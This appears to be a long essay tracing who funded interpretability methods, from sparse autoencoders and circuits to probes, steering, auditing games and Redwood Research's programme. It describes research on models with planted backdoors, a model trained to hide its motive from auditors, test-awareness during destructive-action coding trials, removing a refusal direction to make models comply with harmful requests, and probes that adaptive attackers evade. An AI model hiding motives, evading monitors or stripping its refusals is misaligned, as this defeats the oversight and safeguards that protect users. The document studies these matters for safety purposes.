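The ideas behind sparse autoencoders were already public. Neuroscientists had been using sparse dictionary learning since the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied it to a language model in 2021. Once Anthropic had explained why the technique might help with superposition, several people could try it. Each group, including Anthropic, therefore deserves less credit, since the others would have done most of the same work without it. But the method might not have arrived when it did if none of them had been funded.

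### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer, so researchers next looked for connections between features. In March 2024 Sam Marks, David Bau and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits. They estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected a particular answer and kept only the most influential ones. To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values. If the model still behaves normally, the circuit contains most of what the behaviour depends on. They also removed the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour. One behaviour they tested was choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence.

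Open Philanthropy's postdoctoral grant for Marks probably paid for part of this work. This is the clearest link between a small grant and a method in the main line of interpretability research. The grant may have brought the result forward by a few months, but probably not much more, because a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a similar way of tracing features in May 2024.

The Fudan group also used transcoders, as did Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda in a paper released the following month. While an autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the layer and see which features produce its output. Neither group was essential, since each produced much the same method within about a month of the other.

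Anthropic's attribution graphs followed in March 2025. Its researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can affect every later layer. For each prompt, they held fixed the calculations that decide which words the model attends to. This made the effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication, so they could draw a graph from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. They used such a graph to find the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

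Anthropic paid for the research, but the method drew on outside work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) lists the 2024 transcoder papers before Anthropic's cross-layer version, and cites the Fudan paper among earlier examples of replacing complicated parts of a model with simple linear ones. Anthropic's researchers kept the name "transcoder". One of them, Hoagy Cunningham, had joined the company since 2023.

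Anthropic may not have needed the outside papers. Turning an autoencoder into a transcoder mostly means training it to predict a different set of numbers, and Anthropic's team could probably have thought of that. Arora and colleagues also reproduced the Dallas example in a smaller open-weight model using single neurons instead of transcoders. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear meanings, which fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The outside transcoder research may have saved Anthropic time, but attribution graphs of some kind would probably have appeared without it.

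### Back to single neurons

Arora and colleagues were among several researchers who returned to studying neurons directly. Neurons had looked worse than autoencoder features in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers measured the output of an MLP layer after it had mixed its neurons. Measuring the neurons before that step gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly.

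Arora and Wu had positions at both Stanford and the nonprofit Transluce. In an appeal for donations, Transluce said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding, so donors probably paid for much of the work. Investors funded Goodfire's best-known contributions, which came nine and ten months later.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit he and Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a network seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. Cammarata now believes that no later part of the network recovers that information, and that the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 had more to do with flaws in its design.

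Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of an open-weight model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given one of these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Thirteen days later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported related results from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

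Not everyone accepts the broader argument. Christopher Potts of Stanford, whose interpretability research Open Philanthropy has funded, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open-weight models and found that larger ones use a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but more neurons in total. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest, which would make a complete explanation longer.

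If the case for neurons holds up, sparse autoencoders would turn out to have been partly a detour. That would lower the value of both the lead that grants bought in 2023 and Anthropic's much larger investment. The work on neurons would also be an example of donors supporting a line of research before most companies returned to it, though Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows would probably have taken it up within the year.

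### What authors leave out of their acknowledgements

Authors usually thank people for specific help and often omit the funding that keeps their employer running. Arora and colleagues thank ten people by name and no funders, even though Transluce depends on donations. Sharkey's contribution to the 2023 paper depended on his job at Apollo Research, and the paper doesn't mention the general support Apollo had from donors. Counting only the grants that authors mention therefore understates philanthropy's role.

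Informal influence is even harder to trace, because researchers pick up ideas in conversation or by reading drafts, and few of those exchanges are recorded. Bricken and colleagues are unusually open about who proposed what and whose work they followed. Without their account, Anthropic's paper would look like an independent discovery.

The choice of results also matters, because lists of landmarks tend to favour frontier labs, which publish polished articles with interactive graphics and are more likely to get press coverage. A list based on academic influence might include causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network follows a proposed series of steps, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford published in 2021. One based on philanthropy might start with the circuit Redwood Research found in 2022, which a language model uses to work out who receives an object in a sentence.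 The table below covers only the main line of research, and its verdicts are judgements about what would probably have happened if the funding had been different.

| Result | Date | Payer | Nearest independent equivalent | Time gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in an image model | 2020 | OpenAI | Bau and others matched neurons to concepts | 3 years earlier | Company result; any donor share is untraceable |
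| Attention-head framework and induction heads | 2021–2022 | Anthropic | No close match | None | Company result |
| Locating and editing facts | February 2022 | Not established | Knowledge neurons | 10 months earlier | Similar work already existed |
| Superposition | September 2022 | Anthropic | Sanjeev Arora's work on word meanings | 4 years earlier | Company result with academic roots |
| Sparse autoencoders on artificial data | December 2022 | Conjecture | Bricken and colleagues | 10 months later | Startup result that probably sped up the others |
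| Sparse autoencoders on open language models | September 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and AI Safety Support, with company computing | Bricken and colleagues | Under 5 weeks later | Grants made it slightly earlier and more open |
| Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model | October 2023 | Anthropic | Cunningham and colleagues | Under 5 weeks earlier | Would have come without grants |
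| Sparse feature circuits | March 2024 | Partly Open Philanthropy | Fudan University group | 2 months later | Grant probably saved a few months at most |
| Transcoders | May–June 2024 | Not established | Two groups published separately | About 1 month | Neither group was essential |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | Anthropic | Arora and colleagues | 10 months later | Company result that used outside methods |
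| Small circuits made of neurons | January 2026 | Probably Transluce's donors, in part | Tigges and colleagues | 10 months later | Donors probably made it earlier |
| Short descriptions of most neurons | November 2026 | Goodfire's investors | Shone and Dunlap | 13 days later | Would have come without grants |

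## Who paid for the methods used to audit and monitor models

Labs also use interpretability to audit their models for hidden flaws before release and to monitor them for misuse afterwards. The funding for these methods is harder to trace than the funding for work on features and circuits, because a single paper may have authors from a lab, a nonprofit and a training programme. For some of these methods, but not all, outsiders had the ideas and labs scaled them up.

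### Probes for misuse and deception

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. Their funding came from Canadian research agencies, not AI safety donors.

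Google DeepMind has since put probes into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes reuse activations that Gemini has already computed, whereas having a second language model read every conversation might double the running cost. An Anthropic paper on similar probes, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

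*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose a probe gives ten harmful tokens a score of 5 each and all other tokens −1, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a 20-token prompt the average is 2, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token document with the same ten tokens, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses them. One of the group's new designs therefore uses the highest score instead of the average. The group also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a language model, which worked better than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor.

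Kramár and colleagues name the source of each earlier design they tested. One came from Anthropic, and another was the attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT introduced the attention probe in early 2025, and Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI extended it later that year. Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI was for Belrose's research, so donors probably paid for part of the extension. DeepMind's preferred probe combined attention with a way of scoring short stretches of text that Alex McKenzie and colleagues published in 2025. Outside ideas reached a frontier lab within a year, but DeepMind might have managed without them, since similar scoring had been common in text classification for a decade.

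Newer companies are now building on the labs' probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from Reflection AI that keeps a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Most of the probe designs it was compared with came from the Anthropic and DeepMind papers.

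Anthropic published work on detecting deception before the best-known nonprofit work appeared. In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In April 2024, Anthropic used simple probes to detect when models with deliberately planted backdoors were about to misbehave. Apollo Research, a nonprofit supported by donors, published its tests of deception probes on an open-weight model ten months later. Bilal Chughtai, a co-author, then moved to DeepMind and worked on the Gemini probes.

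### Steering

Researchers usually find a steering direction by comparing activations. Suppose a model's average activation is (3, 1) on prompts that call for a formal answer and (1, 1) on matching prompts that call for a casual one. The difference, (2, 0), is the steering vector. Adding it to the activations should make answers more formal, and subtracting it should make them less so.

In May 2023 Alexander Turner and a team formed through the MATS training programme showed that a model could be steered with a vector made from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In October Andy Zou and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, proposed the name "representation engineering" for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty with such vectors. In December Nina Panickssery, a former MATS fellow, and her co-authors made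 the vectors more reliable by averaging over many pairs of examples.

Donors paid for much of this work, but they probably didn't speed up the development of steering by much. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had already extracted "steering vectors" from a language model in 2022, and within a month of Turner's first results, a Harvard group published a method for steering models towards true answers.

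Anthropic later used steering in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Its researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested with its activations on a matched control prompt. Subtracting the resulting vector reduced signs that the model had recognised a test, so the researchers could check whether it behaved worse without those signs. The audit came just under three years after Turner's post on the basic technique.

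### Refusal and character traits

Perhaps the clearest result that small grants paid for concerns why chat models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. Removing that direction made the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, while adding it made one model refuse to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

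Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began their work on refusal in SPAR, a part-time research programme, and Arditi continued it in MATS. The Long-Term Future Fund paid both of them, and AI Safety Support paid Arditi and another author, Aaquib Syed. A professor at ETH Zürich provided computing. In 2023, Panickssery had suggested looking for a refusal direction, and she mentored the early work. By the time of the paper, she was at Anthropic, and the paper's main supervisor, Neel Nanda, was at DeepMind.

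In this case, outsiders ran every experiment, on models as large as many that companies were selling. Other groups had found directions for harmfulness, but hadn't shown that one direction controlled refusal in so many models. The grants may have brought this result several months sooner. About three months later, researchers at Meta were using the direction to train models that were harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards.

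*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) complicates this result by finding a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. But steering along any of them has a similar effect, so a single direction is still a good approximation for controlling whether a model refuses, though not how it refuses.

Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, used a language model to turn a description of a trait such as flattery into instructions and questions that would bring it out or suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Developers can monitor movement along this vector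 during a conversation, or subtract it to correct a trait that further training introduced by accident.

Chen and Arditi were Anthropic Fellows, so the company paid for this work. A year earlier, Arditi had used much the same mathematics in work funded by philanthropic grants.

### Anthropic's auditing game

An auditing game tests whether methods like these are useful. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Evan Hubinger proposed a version of this in 2021, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a donor-funded nonprofit. Anthropic, where he now works, published a full-scale game in March 2025.

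Anthropic's team first trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. These included favoring recipes that contain chocolate and avoiding advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. Four teams of investigators had to find the common cause, which was that the model was trying to please reward models. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

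Anthropic employed most of the researchers and supplied the model, though some of the researchers had relied on donors before. Sam Marks, the first author, had held the Northeastern postdoctoral position that Open Philanthropy paid for. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) also lists Hoagy Cunningham as an author, and his sparse autoencoder work outside Anthropic had used grants. Anthropic later released an open-source version of the model, so outsiders can play the game too.

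### Asking questions about activations

Probes and steering both require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In a newer approach, a language model describes activations in plain language. In January 2024 researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University published Patchscopes, which places an activation from one prompt into a second prompt written to make the model describe it. An ordinary model often does this badly, because it was never trained to read activations in that form.

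LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released in December 2024, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example combines an activation, a question and the correct answer. For example, researchers might tell a model to talk like a pirate, save its activations and ask another model how the first one is speaking. They know the answer because they wrote the instruction.

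Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of tasks, adding yes-or-no questions about texts and the prediction of words before or after those that produced the activations. They tested the resulting "oracles" on models that concealed information. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, but it also often guessed wrong without any sign of doubt. An oracle can sometimes answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes it hard to tell how much other information it gets from them.

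Adam Karvonen did this work as a MATS fellow, and Coefficient Giving grants supported James Chua and Owain Evans. Three Anthropic researchers ran the experiments on Claude, and Marks and Evans supervised the project jointly. Anthropic lists the paper on its research blog, so counting papers by where they appear would credit the project to the company, even though donors paid the first two authors.

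Researchers outside a lab could afford the computing for this work. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end processor, which would cost about $30 at $3 an hour. But they needed Anthropic to try the method on Claude, because Claude's weights are private. Without the grants, Anthropic could itself have built on LatentQA, and its involvement suggests it would have done so within months.

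### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published a further method in May 2026. It resembles a sparse autoencoder in compressing an activation and then reconstructing it, but the compressed version is a passage of English. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of:

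‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

This goal doesn't require readable English, and some early versions produced gibberish. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%.

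The explanations helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The explanations contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for repeated themes and checking the conclusions by other means.

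Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of the method in a variant of the auditing game, with an AI agent as the investigator. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of trials when it could use the new method, and in under 3% when it couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. This is an improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of trials. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. The method helped the agent find the reason for the odd behaviours, but not many more of the behaviours themselves.

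The other main result concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic reports that explanations referred to a test in 16% of coding trials in which the model could take destructive actions, although the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

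These percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of them referred to a test. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of doing so by mistake, 22% of responses would count. Mistakes at that rate would also have shown up in the real conversations, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, the percentages are better for comparing tests than for judging how often the model "knew" it was being tested.

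All the authors worked at Anthropic, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as an Anthropic Fellow. But Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed something similar in 2023, when both were at Redwood Research. Roger later joined Anthropic and advised the project early on. While preparing the paper, the team learned that Chalnev had independently built a closely related system. So the method would probably have appeared around the same time without Anthropic, though nobody else could have used it to audit Claude.

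### How to count fellows

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot with 10 to 15 places. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time. Anthropic pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, a total of almost $32,000 a month. MATS, a nonprofit, offers $5,000 a month and another $8,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

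The simplest rule is to credit a paper to whoever paid its researchers while they did the work, and to count earlier training as a contribution to their careers. By this rule, persona vectors count as company research and the refusal direction as philanthropic research, even though Arditi worked on both. Activation oracles count as a joint project. If papers were instead credited to whoever trained their researchers, MATS could claim a share of almost everything its 446 fellows did afterwards, including work that a lab paid them to do.

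However, the funder doesn't always choose the research question. Anthropic's mentors propose projects to the company's own fellows, and MATS's *Anthropic* describes a group of mentors from the company who do the same for MATS fellows. Donors may therefore pay for research that a lab wanted, which makes it more likely that the lab would have paid for it without them.

### Outside ideas and lab scale

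The table gives the earliest relevant outside work for each method. In two cases, that work was only a proposal. "Lab use" includes research as well as audits and products.

| Method | Outside work | First author's position | Funder | Lab use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes in a product | October 2016 | University of Montreal | Canadian public agencies | Gemini, by January 2026 | 9 years |
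| Attention probes | Early 2025 | MIT | Not established | DeepMind's Gemini research, January 2026 | Under 1 year |
| Deception probes | December 2022 | Berkeley | Not established | Anthropic, April 2024 | 16 months |
| Steering by comparing prompts | May 2023 | MATS mentor | Not established | Claude Opus 4.6 audit, by February 2026 | Under 3 years |
| Refusal direction | June 2024 | Independent, in MATS | Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support | Meta research, September 2024 | 3 months |
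| Persona vectors | None separate from the lab | Anthropic Fellow | Anthropic | Anthropic, 2025 | None |
| Auditing game | Proposal, 2021 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The institute's donors | Anthropic, March 2025 | Over 3 years |
| LatentQA | December 2024 | Berkeley | Not established | Tests on Claude, December 2025 | 1 year |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | MATS fellow | MATS and Coefficient Giving | Tests on Claude in the same paper | None |
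| Natural language autoencoders | Proposal, 2023 | Redwood Research | Redwood's donors | Claude Opus 4.6 audit, by February 2026 | About 3 years |

Steering, attention probes, LatentQA and the auditing game fit the claim that outsiders had the ideas and labs applied them at scale. In each case, people outside the labs published the basic idea, and a lab later applied it to a model that outsiders couldn't inspect. Activation oracles also fit, although outsiders and lab researchers worked on them together from the start.

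The refusal direction doesn't fit this pattern, because outsiders also did the large-scale work. Persona vectors don't fit either, because they came from fellows paid by Anthropic. Google researchers helped create Patchscopes before LatentQA existed, and DeepMind and Anthropic also invented their own probe designs. Natural language autoencoders are a partial exception, since outsiders had the idea first but Anthropic's inventor came up with it independently.

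Even where the claim is true, it doesn't always favour philanthropy. Public agencies paid for the first linear probes, and the funding behind several of the university papers is unknown. A proposal may also have little effect until someone builds it. The 2023 plan for translating activations into text and back produced no working system for about three years, and donors could have paid for an early attempt on an open-weight model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main stage of training on one such model in a day and a half on 16 processors, which would cost less than $2,000 at $3 per processor-hour.

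## A case study: Redwood Research's interpretability programme

Redwood Research, based in Berkeley, California, had published almost nothing when donors began giving it millions of dollars in 2021. It became one of the largest recipients of philanthropic funding among organisations doing interpretability. Redwood worked out how a small language model completes one type of sentence and devised a strict test for such explanations. It then left the field, partly because its explanations did badly on the test. Its leaders and critics have discussed all this in public, so its funding is easier to trace than most grants.

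### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in four grants in 2021. In August 2022 it gave another $10.7 million, meant to last 18 months. It gave $5.3 million more in 2023, in June according to Longterm Wiki. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $1.3 million. Redwood apparently never received the $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund awarded it in 2022, so lists that count the award as income overstate its budget.

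The Open Philanthropy grants were all for general support, so Redwood could spend the money as it liked. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the grants don't mention interpretability. Besides interpretability, Redwood tried to train a model that would never describe injuries, ran programming bootcamps and managed Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety organisations. About a third of the money from the first two years went to Constellation.

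That leaves about $13.4 million of Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2022 grants for Redwood's own work. If interpretability took between a third and two thirds of it, the programme cost $4.5 million to $9 million, less than the $6.4 million to $12.7 million estimated from all the grants. The fractions are still guesses. The 2023 grant probably added little to the programme's funding, because Redwood was already moving to other research.

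### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers measured its performance by subtracting its score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

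They found a circuit of 26 heads that finds the names, ignores the repeated one and outputs the other. The heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | Also detect the repetition, using information from the previous token heads |
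| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if researchers disable the usual name movers |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues introduced a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the other version. Every other head kept its original output, so the replacement affected the final scores only by the direct route from that head. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been directly helping the model choose.

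Three heads, the name movers, stood out. The researchers then patched the paths into the name movers to see which earlier heads affected what the name movers attended to. They found four S-inhibition heads this way and the remaining heads by repeating the process. Surprisingly, the S-inhibition heads relied more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it performs without the model's other heads. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The gap fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

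A high score doesn't show that the circuit includes everything that matters. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came even closer to the full model's score. But when the researchers disabled all the name movers in the full model, performance fell by only 5%, because the backups took over. So they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, to check whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when they chose heads at random, but when they searched for the most damaging choices, the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, almost as much as the original gap.

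The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

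### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a stricter test. A researcher first states a hypothesis about exactly what information each part of the network carries. The researcher then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

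Suppose a network takes two dice rolls as input and always correctly outputs whether they add up to at least 7. A researcher thinks it tracks only whether each die is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). If so, its activations for a 6 should be interchangeable with those for a 4, and its activations for a 1 with those for a 2. But on a roll of 6 and 1, those swaps change the output from the correct yes to no, because the network responds as if the roll were 4 and 2.

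Across all 36 rolls, the network with random swaps of this kind is right 77.8% of the time. It makes no errors when both dice are low or both are high, but it is right only five times in nine when one is low and the other is high. If the swaps used any roll, regardless of the hypothesis, the network would be right 51.4% of the time. The hypothesis therefore recovers (77.8 − 51.4) / (100 − 51.4), or 54%, of the performance. The high-low distinction matters, but the network clearly uses other information too.

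Redwood used a similar scale, with loss in place of accuracy. For a small model that judged whether brackets were balanced, partial versions of Redwood's explanation recovered 84% and 88% of the performance, while the full version, which made more specific claims, recovered 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple version of the standard explanation recovered 35%. Redwood raised this to 86% by adding details, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

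The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and a wrong explanation can pass if it leaves out a part of the network that sometimes hurts performance.

Causal scrubbing also resembled earlier work. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers were using an early version of causal abstraction by 2020. Both methods swap activations between inputs, but causal abstraction checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, while causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once and checks that performance is preserved. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, later developed the Stanford approach into a general theory of mechanistic interpretability. Some form of causal scrubbing would therefore probably have existed without Redwood.

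### REMIX and the change of direction

Late in 2022, Redwood Research tried to expand its interpretability work through REMIX, a research sprint in Berkeley. It planned to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, paying them and covering their housing and travel. They didn't need experience in the field. They would spend the first week reproducing Redwood's results, then work in small groups to explain new behaviours, testing each explanation with causal scrubbing. Redwood wanted more examples of circuits, people to hire, and practice at running large projects.

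Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, already had doubts about this kind of research. In the announcement he called it "streetlight interpretability", because Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. When Redwood looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris suspected that most of what language models do is more like this than like the circuit for names.

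Causal scrubbing strengthened those doubts. The circuit for names did poorly on the test. Shlegeris later wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that its main contribution was negative results, and added, "This led to us abandoning work on interpretability a few months later". He was glad that Redwood had stopped, and wished it had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

In an earlier comment, Shlegeris said he was "pretty confused" about what the scores meant. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation has the main idea but lacks some details, or that it is too incomplete to be useful for safety.

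Redwood's leaders gave a fuller argument in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Shlegeris, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and others. Most of a language model's performance comes from abilities that much weaker models also have, such as basic grammar. On a scale where simple word statistics score 0% and GPT-4 scores 100%, GPT-3.5 would score roughly 98%. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance could therefore miss everything that makes it more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than GPT-3.5.

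Nanda replied that the important differences might be in a few cases where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that researchers could study those directly. He also thought that swapping activations can itself disrupt a model, so the test may have caused some of the missing performance. Both points seem reasonable, but neither shows that the existing explanations were good enough. Greenblatt still thought mechanistic interpretability deserved some funding.

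Redwood moved on to AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them. By July 2025 Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models, according to an interview with Wiblin. He now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. Redwood had reached a similar conclusion more than two years earlier, though Shlegeris doesn't think its negative results influenced many people.

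### What other researchers used

The circuit for names has had more influence than the test. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare new findings with the known circuit. AI models have also learned about the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main types of head but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

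The method for finding circuits also spread. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the circuit paper, later helped develop ACDC, which automates part of the search. A researcher gives ACDC a model, a dataset and a measure of performance. ACDC then removes the model's connections one at a time, keeping those that make a large difference to that measure. One of ACDC's authors has said that causal scrubbing inspired it.

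Conmy also studied one of the negative name movers, through Nanda's mentoring in the MATS programme. With Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing, he found that the head mostly stops the model from repeating words when it shouldn't. This explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, or 30–40% in a more specific version. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later examined the quality of published circuits and reported that two of those it tested could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

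Several of Redwood's researchers later worked elsewhere. Conmy joined Google DeepMind, and Ansh Radhakrishnan, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing work, went to Anthropic. His co-author Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill joined Apollo Research and led its tests of deception probes. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* lists a fourth researcher, Lawrence Chan, among people working on evaluations. Jacob Steinhardt, who was already a professor at Berkeley when he advised on the circuit paper, later co-founded Transluce. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were still at Redwood in January 2026, when they released *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

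It's hard to say when other researchers would have found a similar circuit without Redwood. Path patching extended a method that Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied to language models in 2020, and Anthropic had already described induction heads. In July 2023, Google DeepMind published a study of how a much larger model answers multiple-choice questions, but its researchers could have read Redwood's paper by then. Redwood's grants may have brought the first detailed circuit of this kind forward by several months to a year. They also paid for a shared example on which the field could test new methods, which a company might have been slower to provide.

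### Was it worth the money?

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics argued that Redwood had produced too little for its budget. They thought the circuit paper was good, but no more impressive than work by two independent researchers on how a network learned modular addition, or work by two PhD students on finding true statements in a model's activations. They also criticised Redwood for hiring too few experienced machine learning researchers, expanding before its plans were clear and publishing much of its work only on internet forums.

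The critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year, and put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much. That figure included Constellation. Without it, Redwood had about $7 million a year, a little over twice as much as the Berkeley centre. The critics also estimated that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, which is $6 million to $10 million less than the roughly $14 million it had for its own operations in that time.

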